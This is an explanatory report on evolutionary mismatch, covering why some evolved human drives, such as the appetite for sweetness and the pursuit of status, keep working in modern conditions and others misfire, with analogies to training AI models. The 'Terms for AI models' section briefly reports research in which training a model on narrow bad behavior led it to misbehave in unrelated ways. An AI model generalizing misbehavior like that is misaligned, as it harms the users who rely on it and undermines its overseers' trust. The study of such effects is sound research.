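# Which features predicted whether an evolved human drive generalized to modern conditions

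## What it means for an evolved drive to generalize

An evolved drive is a motivation to seek or avoid something, such as hunger, fear of heights or the wish for other people's respect, that spread through a species because ancestors who had it left more descendants. Human drives evolved in conditions very unlike modern ones, some in hunter-gatherer bands and others in mammals that lived long before humans, but they now operate among supermarkets, contraceptives and telephones. A drive generalizes if it still serves its original function in the new conditions, as many drives do, though some plainly don't.

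The appetite for sweetness is the standard example of a drive that has gone wrong. For most of human history, sweet food was ripe fruit or honey, and people who sought it out were better fed. Sugar is now cheap and available everywhere, and people like it as much as ever. ProSocial World's *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024), a tutorial by Lloyd, Rao, Wilson and Sober, describes this combination of appetite and abundance as detrimental to health.

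The drive for status, by contrast, is often judged to have generalized well. People pursue job titles, prizes and online followers hard, though none of these existed when the drive evolved. Eli Tyre counted this as a success for evolution in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight informally scored how well human drives have carried over and gave status ten out of ten.

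The drives for sweetness and status are both still strong, and both now respond to things our ancestors never encountered. The verdicts on them differ partly because the drives differ and partly because critics apply different standards. They judge sweetness by its effect on the body, but status by whether people still want it.

### Why there is no drive for fitness itself

When individuals differ in a trait that children tend to inherit from their parents, natural selection makes the variants that lead to more descendants more common. Reproductive fitness is success in passing on genes, including through relatives who carry copies of the same genes.

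Selection favors only fitness, but hardly anyone wants fitness itself. In dynomight's example, someone who buys a grapefruit will say she is hungry, not that she wants more copies of her genes in later generations. Sperm donation is better evidence. dynomight mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000 biological children, far more than a man could expect from ordinary family life. If men wanted fitness as such, sperm banks would have more volunteers than they could accept.

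A desire for fitness would have been of little use to our ancestors, because they could not perceive how many grandchildren a choice would lead to, would have learned the result only decades later, and lacked the knowledge to predict it. A liking for fruit, a fear of cliffs and an attachment to one's infants got much the same results without any calculation. So selection favored motives like these, each of which tended to bring about a state of the world that was correlated with fitness at the time. That state, such as being nourished, is the drive's *target*. A *cue* is a perceptible sign that used to go with the target, as sweetness went with nourishing food.

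A drive can fail to generalize when its cue and target no longer occur together. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with water in *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*. Ancestral humans needed to find water, which always had both a certain smell and a certain feel. People who drank whatever smelled like water would have behaved identically to people who drank whatever felt like water, so if both checks were equally easy, selection could not have favored one over the other. If their descendants were offered a liquid with the smell but not the feel, the first group would drink it and the second would not, a difference that their ancestors' behavior could not have revealed.

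A drive's "target" is shorthand for the route by which the drive used to raise fitness. Selection never favored the target for its own sake, as dynomight concedes. A man with a gift for making attractive people laugh doesn't pass it on if he never has children. The shorthand can be abused by looking at what people do now and declaring that this is what the drive was for. By that method, the hours people spend on short videos would count as an evolutionary success. The target therefore has to be identified from ancestral conditions, before looking at the modern results.

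### Three yardsticks

Writers on this subject use at least three standards of success and often switch between them. A drive meets the *pursuit* standard if people still seek what it originally led them to seek, the *target* standard if seeking it still tends to secure the drive's target, and the *reproduction* standard if seeking it still increases the number of descendants.

| Drive, with its target | Pursuit | Target | Reproduction |
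|---|---|---|---|
| Appetite for sweetness (being nourished) | Yes | Often not, where sugar is cheap | Unclear, since much of the harm comes late in life |
| Sexual desire (conceiving a child) | Yes | Mostly not, where people use contraception | Yes, but much less than before contraception |
| Pursuit of status (having the regard and deference of one's group) | Yes | Mostly | Disputed |

dynomight's scores measure pursuit. Zero means that modern people disregard a goal, ten that they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did, and dynomight says openly that the numbers are made up. Seven goals average 8.2. Food, warmth and other bodily needs get 9.5, with just half a point off because most people don't eat well. A standard by which the modern diet costs half a point is not going to separate sweetness from status.

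How well sexual desire generalized depends more on the choice of measure than it does for the other drives. With contraception, a couple can act on the desire for decades and conceive only twice, or never. Yet people still have children despite birth control, and most of those children are conceived through sex. People also freeze eggs and undergo difficult fertility treatments to have children, but that reflects the wish for children rather than sexual desire.

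The "mostly" for status is open to challenge. Hanson proposes that people judge their own rank by their absolute wealth. On his account, this worked while average wealth barely changed between generations, but it has misled nearly everyone since the industrial revolution, because people who have grown rich along with their neighbors feel like an elite. If he is right, this cue no longer tracks its target either, and people overinvest in status at the expense of having children. His evidence for this interesting guess is that it fits many broad trends at once, including longer lives, less violence and lower fertility. But each of those trends has rival explanations, and Hanson later added that his account of fertility needs a further assumption about why people who feel like royalty don't have as many children as royalty did.

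Measuring success by reproduction also gives different results for a species and for a single drive. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts copies of human genes and concludes that humans are an enormous success. That is hard to dispute for the species, with billions of people alive, but the total can't show whether the taste for sugar or the desire for status raised or lowered it.

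In the rest of this report, a drive has *held up* if it still tends to secure its target in modern conditions, and it *misfires* if it is still active but no longer tends to do so. Pursuit is too lenient a test because almost any drive that people still feel would pass. Reproduction is too blunt a test because birth rates depend on contraception, schooling, housing and much else, and when they fall, every drive scores lower. Fear of heights, for example, prevents falls as well as it ever did, whether or not the people it saves have children.

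Under the target yardstick, the verdict can depend on how one words the target. If the target of the sweet tooth is taking in energy, the drive works all too well. Egeland (2024), in *Mismatch Resistance and the Problem of Evolutionary Novelty*, makes a similar point that the mechanisms behind the taste for sweet and salty food may be performing the function they evolved for while doing people no good. "Being nourished" is the better wording, because extra energy raised fitness only as far as it kept the body in working order. Still, biology doesn't settle how broad the wording should be. A broad enough wording makes having descendants the target of every drive, and a narrow enough one reduces the target to the cue. It is therefore sensible to check whether the verdict holds under a slightly different wording.

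### Evolutionary mismatch

*Evolutionary mismatch* occurs when a trait loses its value because the environment has changed since the trait evolved. ProSocial World's tutorial breaks it into a trait (T), the environment in which the trait evolved (E1) and a new environment in which it harms fitness or well-being (E2). For example, some water insects find ponds by the polarized light that water reflects. Their attraction to this light is T, natural water surfaces are E1, and E2 is a landscape with solar panels, on which the insects lay their eggs.

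Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, strip the idea down further. They need only a phenotype P (an organism's observable characteristics), its actual environment, a reference environment and a currency, which is usually fitness, W. There is a mismatch if

W(P, actual) < W(P, reference).

The reference point for evolutionary mismatch is the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", which is a weighted summary of the conditions the organism's ancestors lived through while the trait evolved, not a place or a date.

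Bourrat and Griffiths work through a case from nutrition in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*. Many animals, including humans, eat until they have enough protein, taking in whatever fat and carbohydrate come with it. If protein supplies a share s of the energy in the available food, a person who needs an amount p of energy from protein will also eat p(1 − s)/s of energy from fat and carbohydrate. Lowering s from 14% to 12.5% raises that amount from 6.14p to 7p, an increase of 14%. This habit did little damage when low-protein food was rare, but now that such food is everywhere, it may lead to steady overeating. Bourrat and Griffiths offer this as a hypothesis, since the causes of obesity remain unsettled. The case is also a good test of the wording problem, because the appetite for protein still gets people enough protein while their overall nutrition gets worse.

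Definitions of mismatch differ mainly in how badly a trait must do in the new environment. On the relative reading, which Griffiths and Bourrat adopt, a trait is mismatched if it does worse now than it did in the ancestral environment. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* (Lea, Clark and colleagues, 2023) turns this reading into three tests for disease: the condition must be more common or more severe in the new environment, a specific environmental difference must account for it, and a bodily mechanism must connect the two. Egeland wants an absolute reading as well, on which W must have been above 1 in the ancestral environment and must now be below 1, where 1 means that an individual exactly replaces itself. If a trait's bearers used to leave 3 surviving offspring each and now leave 2.5, the trait is mismatched on the relative reading but not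 on Egeland's absolute one, which seems the more natural description.

Both formulas are flawed because W describes a whole individual rather than one trait. In a country where couples average fewer than two children, the typical person with good eyesight falls below replacement, so good eyesight looks mismatched under Egeland's formula. Fixing this requires comparing people who differ in the trait and in as little else as possible, which is hard. From here on, "mismatch" has the relative sense, mainly because researchers can check it by comparing groups, without establishing anyone's lifetime number of descendants.

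Nathan Cofnas's 2016 definition of mismatch leaves out fitness, and Egeland rejects it, as do Bourrat and Griffiths. Cofnas counts any change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effects it evolved to produce, or makes it worse at producing them. By this definition, a mouse that evolved to escape cats is mismatched in a house without cats, even though it is better off there. Bourrat and Griffiths reply that mice have always lived in houses both with and without cats and adjust to either, and that nobody in medicine uses the word Cofnas's way. They are probably right about the word, but Cofnas was describing something real, and the target yardstick is closer to his definition than to theirs. A misfire is therefore different from a mismatch in the fitness-based sense. When someone's heart pounds at a horror film, their fear is misfiring, but it doesn't reduce their fitness.

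### Four features of a drive

Four features might predict which drives generalize to modern conditions. One is *abstractness of target*, which is how far the target is from anything the senses register directly. Warm skin is a concrete target, while the respect of colleagues is abstract because a person has to infer it from invitations, tones of voice and who gets interrupted in meetings.

In *lifetime learning*, an individual's own experience changes what a drive responds to. For example, coffee tastes bitter to a child, but the same person may need it every morning twenty years later.

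*Social reinforcement* is the reward or punishment of a behavior through other people's approval or disapproval, as when parents keep asking a married daughter about grandchildren. dynomight suspects that this matters a great deal for the wish to have children, and would expect to want them less after growing up in a culture that looked down on having babies. Social reinforcement overlaps with lifetime learning, because approval is one of the things people learn from. They are still distinct, because someone can learn to dislike oysters after eating a bad one alone, and disapproval can restrain people's behavior for years without changing what they want.

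*Tie to perception* is the extent to which fixed perceptual cues trigger a drive regardless of what the person knows or believes. For example, many visitors who step onto a glass floor in a tall building grip the rail even though they know the floor will hold them.

Abstractness describes what a drive is for, and tie to perception describes what sets it off, so a drive can have both an abstract target and a tight tie to perception. Disgust is an example. Its target is avoiding infection by germs that nobody can see, yet a ripe cheese can turn the stomach of someone who knows that it is safe. Caution around a kitchen stove has a concrete target, unburned skin, but a loose tie to perception. People keep their hands off a burner that looks the same hot or cold because they know that someone has just switched it off. A drive with an abstract target must work through cues of some kind, but the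 abstractness of the target does not determine whether those cues are fixed at birth or learned.

### Terms for AI models

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well on chosen examples or tasks. A *trained disposition* is a stable tendency the model acquires in training, such as honesty or refusing harmful requests. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller, more specialized set of material. A *capability gain* is an increase in what a model can do, whether from further training, greater size or new tools. A situation is *out of distribution* if it is unlike those the model was trained on, as a candy aisle is unlike anything in which the human sweet tooth evolved. Both good and bad dispositions can spread beyond the situations used in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently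 beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found that their behavior also improved in areas the training had not covered. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) summarized, Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, said that training a well-behaved model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave in unrelated ways.

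## Theory: when fixed cues fail and when learning helps

An animal usually has to decide whether to approach something before it knows what the thing is worth. Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical framework for such decisions. Psychologists developed it to study how people detect faint signals in noise, and biologists now use it to predict which animals will cope with conditions their ancestors never faced.

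Suppose that approaching a good item brings a benefit B, approaching a bad one brings a cost C, and walking past brings nothing. If p is the probability that an item is good, given the cue it shows, then approaching pays on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C/(B + C).

In an invented example, an animal lives on red berries. It gains 5 units of energy from a good berry and loses 10 from a toxic one, so eating yields a net gain on average only if the chance that a berry is good exceeds a threshold of 10/15, or 0.67. For thousands of generations, 90% of red berries are good, and eating one yields an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = +3.5. Selection favors animals that eat whatever is red. Then a toxic plant with identical berries spreads until only half of the red berries are good. The average falls to 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5, and the animal would do better to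 avoid them. An animal with an inborn response to red keeps eating them because they look the same as before.

The payoffs can also change while the odds stay the same. If the animal already has nearly all the energy it can use, B might drop from 5 to 1. The threshold then rises to 10/11, or 0.91, so the berries are no longer worth eating even if 90% of them are still good. Cheap sugar is probably closer to this case than to the toxic berries, because sweetness still predicts energy but extra energy now brings little benefit.

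The harm each kind of mistake did in the past also affects which mistakes an animal makes in a new environment. If eating the wrong food used to kill and missing a meal hardly mattered, C was large compared with B, and the descendants will refuse a lot of harmless food. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, a review of cases in which rapid change makes animals prefer options that harm them, applies the same reasoning to prey. Where familiar predators were very dangerous and false alarms did little harm, prey tend to flee from unfamiliar predators too, without having to learn to. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2021) extends the calculation to the choice between approaching, avoiding and ignoring. This separates severe errors, such as approaching a danger, from moderate ones, such as ignoring it.

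### What a learner gains and what it pays

Suppose a second animal eats its first ten red berries as a trial. If at least seven are good, it keeps eating red berries for life; otherwise, it stops. Each animal comes across 100 red berries in its lifetime.

| Average lifetime payoff | 90% of berries good | 50% of berries good |
|---|---|---|
| Eats every red berry | +350 | −250 |
| Decides after ten berries | +346 | −64 |
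| Never eats red berries | 0 | 0 |

In the old environment, the learner loses about 4 units because 1.3% of the time an unlucky run makes it stop eating good food. In the new one, it loses an average of 25 units on the ten trial berries and another 39 because in 17% of lifetimes a misleadingly good run leads it to keep eating. The total of −64 is much better than −250, but inheriting an aversion to red would be better still.

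With these numbers, the learner does better even if only one generation in forty faces the bad environment. Animals don't learn everything, partly because the ability to learn itself uses resources. If it took 20 units out of every life, the bad environment would have to occur about once in eight generations before learners did better. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) compared learners with genetically fixed foragers in a model of animals searching for patches of food. It argues that, in general, the value of information depends on what it takes to collect as well as on its use.

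Breeding experiments have measured the disadvantages of better learning. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, reviews work on fruit flies that a laboratory in Lausanne bred for better learning. Their lifespans were 15% shorter in females and 10% shorter in males than those of unselected flies. Their larvae also did worse when food was short. In crowded vials shared with a standard competitor strain, larvae from unselected stock made up about 80% of the survivors, but larvae from the improved stock made up only about 55%. Conversely, flies bred to grow on very poor food learned less well.

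The berry learner had an advantage over many animals because it began by eating the berries. An animal that avoids red berries from birth never collects the evidence that would change its behavior, because it would have to sample them to discover that they had become valuable.

Whether an animal benefits from sampling alternatives depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose a familiar food patch always yields 3 units a visit, while another yields 10 in a good season and nothing in a bad one, and one season in five is good. The second patch averages only 2 units a visit. But an animal that makes 20 visits a season, checks the second patch on the first visit and then stays with the better patch gets 428 units over five seasons, one of them good, compared with 300 for an animal that never checks. If the second patch switched at random between visits, checking it would not help the animal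 predict the next visit, and if it never switched, the animal would need to check only once. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* therefore predicts the most sampling in species whose ancestors experienced a moderate rate of change and could explore at little risk.

### Closed and open programs

The usual terms for this contrast come from the biologist Ernst Mayr's 1974 paper *Behavior Programs and Evolutionary Strategies*. A *closed program* is a genetic program for behavior that experience hardly alters, while an *open program* can incorporate information the animal picks up during its life. Mayr expected closed programs in short-lived animals, which have little time to learn, and open ones in species with long parental care. He also expected behavior toward members of the same species to be more closed than behavior toward food or habitat, because a courtship signal has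 to be unmistakable.

The point about short lives now looks weak, because fruit flies can learn in several ways even though their generations can be as short as two weeks. The point about other members of the species also fits humans poorly, because much of human social behavior depends on local languages and customs that nobody is born knowing.

The terms "open" and "closed" are still useful if one asks which part of a drive is open. A child doesn't have to learn to like sugar but does have to learn which cupboard holds the biscuits, so the liking is mostly closed and the means of satisfying it are wide open. Learning how to satisfy the liking makes people better at getting sweet things but doesn't show them whether sweet things are good for them. It shouldn't be counted as lifetime learning, because the drive still responds to the same thing.

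### When selection favors learning

Biologists have long said that learning evolves because environments change, but change can also select against learning. *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2016) points out this paradox and resolves it by splitting change into two quantities. The first is the certainty of the best action, which is how often the same action is best regardless of what the animal experiences. The second is the reliability of experience, which is how often the animal's past experience points to the action that is best now.

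The simplest version has two actions, one of which is best with probability f. An animal that always takes that action is right a fraction f of the time. An animal that follows its experience is right a fraction r of the time, where r is the reliability of the experience. If learning costs k on the same scale, it wins when

r − k > f.

In *What makes information valuable*, McLinn and Stephens derived the costless form of this rule for signals, which is to follow a signal when its reliability (r) exceeds the certainty of the environment (f). If r is 0.8, a fixed response is better when f is 0.9, even though experience is informative, but learning is better when f is 0.6. Change between generations favors learning because it lowers f, while change within a lifetime works against learning because early lessons go out of date, which lowers r.

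The Lausanne experiments tested this directly in flies. Female flies spent three hours with two surfaces for laying eggs, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple. One surface also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies can taste but not smell. The experimenters then offered fresh surfaces without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavor that had not been bitter. They alternated the good flavor between generations, so no inborn preference for one flavor could stay useful for long. In the terms of the model, r was close to 1 and f was 0.5, which is about as favorable to learning as conditions get. *Experimental evolution, behavior and genetics* (Versace, 2015) puts the rise in good learners at about 15 generations. Within two dozen generations, every selected population learned robustly, while unselected flies showed no detectable learning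 in the same test. The unselected flies could match them with enough extra training, so the selected flies had evolved faster learning and longer memory.

That experiment shows that selection can improve learning, but not when it will, because the conditions never varied. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, used the same egg-laying method but, over 30 generations, varied how consistently one surface was the right one and how well the flies' earlier experience with quinine predicted which surface that would be. The two quantities interacted, as the model requires. Some patterns of change produced better learners, while others favored unlearned preference.

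*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Aimee Dunlap's dissertation (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports this experiment and a second one that ran for 40 generations. In the second, smell was a reliable guide for some fly populations and color for others. Each group evolved to learn better about its reliable cue than about the other. Biologists call such a bias *prepared learning*. The textbook example, also cited in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, is that rats readily connect an upset stomach with a taste but not with a light or a sound. The ancestral environment therefore influences learned responses too, because selection shapes what an animal learns easily.

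These are good experiments, but Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe the literature of direct tests as still small and complain that "change" means different things in different models. Nobody can measure f and r for a human drive over the Pleistocene. The condition r − k > f explains why ancestors came to learn about something, given how reliable experience was for them. It doesn't directly answer the question about modern life, because whether their descendants benefit depends on how reliable the same kind of experience is today.

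### Adaptation to variability

The anthropologist Rick Potts used the name *variability selection* in 1998 for selection by conditions that keep changing. He argued that it produces adaptations flexible enough to be useful in many habitats. Human ancestors plausibly underwent it, since much of their evolution took place in East Africa, where the landscape and climate have been extremely variable over the past ten million years.

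Egeland uses this idea to explain why many traits still work in environments quite unlike those in which they evolved. Most people, for example, manage to buy nutritious food in a supermarket while keeping to a budget. Egeland calls a trait *mismatch resistant* if it is relatively unlikely to become harmful as its bearers move further from ancestral conditions, and expects such traits where selection pressures varied. The layout of the human face is the same everywhere, so it should favor quick, inflexible responses, whereas social life is complicated and changeable, so it should favor responses that experience can modify.

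One objection is that nothing can be adapted to novelty as such, because selection can act only on what ancestors encountered. The psychologists Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, whom Egeland quotes, wrote that "adaptation is impossible without some environmental signal". Some evolutionary psychologists go further and say that only stable, recurring features of the environment shape adaptations, so anything useful a mechanism does in new conditions is a by-product.

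Egeland concedes there is no adaptation to novelty as such, but thinks selection can favor mechanisms that deal well with many kinds of change. The immune system is the best example. It produces a wide variety of antibodies at random and selects those that work against the invader, so it can defeat a parasite that no ancestor ever met, whether that success counts as an adaptation or a by-product.

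The Lausanne flies offer some support for this reply. The experimenters had selected them for learning to associate fruit flavors with bitterness, but the flies also became better at associating an airborne odor with violent shaking. That task uses another sense and requires no action from the fly during training. Selection on one narrow problem had therefore improved a more general ability. However, an attempt to select directly for learning about odors and shaking got no response, which makes the evidence a little less clear.

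Even a general mechanism works only within a certain range of conditions. Human ancestors lived through wet and dry periods, and through plenty and famine, but none of them lived through permanent plenty. An ability to adjust between conditions that used to alternate may not help people when one of those conditions becomes permanent.

Mismatch resistance is also a weak predictor. A trait qualifies only if, on balance, it has not been harmful across the environments its bearers have met since it evolved. The label therefore describes past success, which is some reason to expect more success but doesn't explain it. Egeland names no specific trait as a mismatch-resistant adaptation. Applying the idea to human drives requires a sign of flexibility that one can check before knowing how the drive turned out, and the obvious one is lifetime learning.

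### What a learner learns from

The berry example assumed that the animal could tell a good berry from a bad one after eating it. A real animal can judge only by further cues, such as a pleasant taste, a full stomach or nausea an hour later. Evolution therefore has to supply the reward as well as the ability to learn from it. If sweetness were the reward for eating red berries, and the toxic ones were just as sweet, ten trial berries would teach the animal to eat more.

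Computer simulations can show what sort of rewards evolve. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman built a grid world containing plants to eat, predators and simple creatures. Each creature had two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the creature's present situation was. The creature inherited this network and could not alter it, so its evaluations were closed, in Mayr's terms. The action network chose the creature's moves. Its actions were open, because the creature became more likely to repeat moves that raised the score and less likely to repeat moves that lowered it.

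In Ackley and Littman's simulation, creatures that ran out of energy died and those that stored enough reproduced, so useful evaluations spread without the researchers specifying that food was good. Populations that could both evolve and learn were more successful at surviving to the end of the simulation than populations that could do only one of these or neither.

Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far beyond the usual limit. As its members came to inherit more of the right behavior, their evaluations mattered less, and harmful mutations in the evaluation network could build up because the inherited behavior compensated for them. Ackley and Littman called this *shielding*. The population eventually died out. For drives, this implies that where good habits were inborn, selection may have done little to keep the underlying preferences accurate. A new environment that made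 the habits useless would then leave the animal to learn from bad preferences.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked a more precise question in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). If an agent learns throughout its life from a reward function R, and F measures the fitness of the life it ends up living, which R gives the highest average F? They wrote this as

R* = arg max E[F(life of an agent that learns from R)],

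with the average taken over the environments that the agent might be born into. One might expect R* to be F itself. For an agent with unlimited time and computing power, no other reward could do better. For a limited learner, another one often does.

In one experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its fitness was the amount of time it was not hungry. The search covered reward functions that gave different values to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best ones penalized thirst, even though thirst was not part of the fitness measure. An agent rewarded only for not being hungry had to discover by chance that drinking allowed it to eat, which took too much of its life.

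In another experiment, the agent had to learn to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of every life. The best reward functions in that version gave reward for opening boxes as well as for eating, so the agent practiced opening them before they held any food. This practice might have looked like play to an observer who saw only the first half of the agent's life.

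These agents are very simple, and the researchers chose which reward functions to search, but the result doesn't depend much on the details. A reward function that speeds up learning does so by rewarding behavior that usually leads to fitness, and it keeps rewarding that behavior even when it no longer does. If the boxes had stayed empty permanently, the same agent would still have been rewarded for opening them.

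### What the theory predicts for human drives

Learning within a lifetime should help a drive generalize when the feedback comes from the outcome the drive evolved to promote, or from something that still correlates with it. Sunburn, for example, provides such feedback within a day. But someone who eats too much sugar feels pleasure at once and becomes ill perhaps thirty years later, so they can learn in time only from the pleasure.

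| Source of the response | Cue still goes with target | Cue and target have come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn and fixed | Holds up, at little cost | Misfires |
| Learned from effects on the target | Holds up, after some costly mistakes | Can recover |
| Learned from the pleasure of the cue | Holds up | Misfires, with growing skill |

Recovery also requires that people meet the situation more than once, survive their mistakes and keep trying alternatives. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* adds that if an option's rewards have always been erratic but good on average, an animal will tend to treat a run of losses as bad luck and persist long after the option has gone bad. A tight tie to perception can also block the learning that would correct it, because, as Kawecki describes, an animal with a strong inborn preference for the worse of two options seldom tries the better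 one and may not learn to prefer it when it does.

Tying a drive tightly to a fixed cue is not a disadvantage as long as the cue remains accurate. It may even help, because an animal that had to learn about cliffs from experience could die before it learned to avoid them. The theory therefore predicts that perceptually triggered drives misfire where the cue no longer reliably indicates the target, rather than in general. A fair test has to establish whether the cue is still reliable before looking at how well the drive works.

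The cues that no longer predict what they did when the drives evolved are unlikely to be a random selection. Gravity works as it did in the Pleistocene, and there is little profit in imitating a dangerous height. Sweetness is cheap to manufacture, and people will pay for it. Part of any difference in how well fear of heights and appetite for sugar generalized may therefore come from other people's incentives, even if both drives are tied equally tightly to sensory cues.

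## Theory: whether evolution can aim a drive at an abstract goal

People have to infer their standing in a group, and the evidence for it is very different in a law firm than in a skate park. Yet status is the usual example of a drive that generalized well, which is hard to explain if drives work through cues.

How awkward it is depends on what people want when they pursue status. Status-seeking might, like disgust, respond to a simple cue that used to accompany its abstract target. Or evolution might have made people want status itself, in whatever form it comes. The second possibility would help explain why the drive survived so much change, since people who want status itself will drop a cue once they learn that it no longer indicates status.

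### Proxies close to the senses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in several essays that evolution gave humans only proxies, meaning many separate desires for things that used to correlate with having descendants. He called this collection of desires "godshatter". He pointed out that nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of genetic fitness, and that people feel no instinctive horror of condoms. He contrasted humans with imaginary creatures that care only about fitness. These creatures would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and would lose interest in candy on learning that it harmed them.

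Selection clearly did not produce creatures with a drive aimed at an abstract goal. People often add the bolder claim that it could not have. On this view, genes can build a reaction to a taste or a touch but not to an idea, so every drive must respond to something close to the senses, which leaves it liable to misfire when conditions change.

### Why genes may be unable to point at a concept

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason for the bolder claim in 2022. He assumed that the cortex, the outer part of the brain, starts out more or less random and learns its concepts. For genes to make people afraid of death directly, they would have to specify a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death. That circuit would have to connect to the cells that carry the concept. But those cells acquire the concept only after birth, and they are probably different cells in different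 people, so no fixed wiring plan could include the connection. In contrast, the nerve cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places, so genes could wire them to a detector for cute faces and wire the detector to reward.

Turner listed other thoughts that genes could not detect for the same reason, such as the thought that someone else has higher status.

Perhaps concepts form in similar positions relative to one another, so that the concept of a person is always a certain distance from the cells that detect edges and shapes. Turner objected that the brains of people blind from birth are organized very differently. In their brains, a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would connect to something else. They would then care less about others than sighted people do, but they don't.

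A critic of Turner's had the better idea that genes might pick out a concept by examples instead of by its location in the brain. Death, for example, follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. A circuit could attach fear to whichever learned concept best fits these descriptions, wherever it has formed, even if the person also believed in ghosts. However, children often need an adult to tell them that death is bad and isn't a long sleep. If the fear were inborn and needed only the concept, they should become afraid as soon as they understood it.

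Turner considered it unlikely but not impossible that genes could reach such thoughts. He put the chance that they reach several interesting kinds at about 8%, cut it to 3% in August 2022 and raised it to 30% in October 2024. He made the last change because of *gradient routing*, a technique for training artificial neural networks that confines chosen lessons to chosen parts of the network. If genes can do something similar, they might roughly control where in the brain a concept forms, which could let them target it. Turner's argument is a good reason for doubt, but it is far from a proof, since an analogy was enough to change his estimate this much.

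Another, cruder argument is that the genome is too small to hold a list of everything an adult wants. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* notes that humans have around 25,000 genes and about 100 trillion connections between brain cells. The commenter guesses that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing all of an adult's desires would take millions or billions. The genome might still have room for a single well-chosen abstraction.

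### Status as a counterexample

In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Tyre argues that status is an abstract goal. Its markers include money, technical skill, citation counts and military success. These vary between subcultures and keep changing, yet people recognize them and plan for decades to acquire them, in careers that did not exist in ancestral environments.

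Tyre compares the desire for status with male sexual desire, for which it is easy to list features close to the senses, such as long legs and unwrinkled skin. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile finds her no less attractive. Tyre cannot write such a list for status. The brain may well use sensory evidence, such as how long people look at someone, to work out who ranks where. But a desire to be looked at would not explain why people want prestige on internet forums, where members have reputations but never see each other's faces.

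When asked why status should be special, given that curiosity and romantic love also generalized, Tyre replied that people can be motivated by curiosity or love without having a concept of either. Curious people follow whatever interests them and seldom plan to maximize their curiosity, whereas some people make plans that are best described as maximizing their status.

The post met a lot of resistance, and Tyre later called it badly written and restated the point more narrowly. Evolution failed to make humans pursue fitness, and its success with status does not show that aligning AI will be easy. But the status example undermines one explanation of the failure, that evolution cannot instill any goal above the level of the senses. This version is much easier to defend because it requires only one good case and doesn't depend on whether status still helps people have children.

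One commenter thought that Tyre was still conflating several questions. Tyre's evidence concerns whether the desire for status can depend on people's understanding of the world and whether they can plan for years to satisfy it. Both are true, but they are equally true of the desire for children. This leaves open whether all of someone's status-related desires serve a single purpose, and whether that purpose matches anything definable without looking at what people happen to pursue. Yudkowsky's essays were mainly about those questions of unity and precision. The criticism is fair, because nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people aim at it.

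### Approval as the reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety, thinks evolution produced status-seeking without giving anyone a concept of status. In his example, Bob wants to sit at the popular table at lunch, and at dinner he dreams of being a movie star. An observer can call both desires status-seeking, but nothing in Bob's mind has to connect them. Some inborn system only has to mark each imagined future as desirable.

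Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) defines a reward as a signal inside the brain, so eating cheese causes several rewards, but the cheese itself is not one. It defines a desire as a learned concept that came to seem good because it was active just before a reward. A desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. The inborn part of this system can therefore be small, as long as it sends the reward signal at the right moments.

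No sense organ registers other people's opinions, so a signal that tracks them has to come from something else. Byrnes proposed a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). It begins with crude detectors in the brainstem that respond to human faces, voices and eye contact, much as others respond to scuttling spiders. Other parts of the brain then learn which concepts tend to be active when a detector fires. Those concepts can later trigger the reaction on their own, which is why people get jittery when told there is a spider behind them.

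The circuit can use the same kind of learning to detect what someone else feels. During life, a person's brain learns which of its concepts go with that person's own pleasure. Byrnes suggests that when another person catches our attention, the brain briefly stops attending to signals from its own body, so any idea of pleasure active in that moment belongs to its picture of the other person. An inborn circuit turns this into reward if the other person seems like a friend, or into displeasure if they seem like an enemy. The effect is larger when the encounter feels important.

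The circuit described so far produces sympathy and spite. The wish for approval comes from when the circuit fires. It fires strongly when someone makes eye contact with us or walks up and says "hey", and at those moments the other person is almost always thinking about us. Over the years, much of the reward therefore comes from other people's pleasure in us, and we learn to want to be liked and admired. Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025) calls this part of the signal *Approval Reward* and traces several other habits to it, including seeking credit, avoiding blame and following the norms of people one admires.

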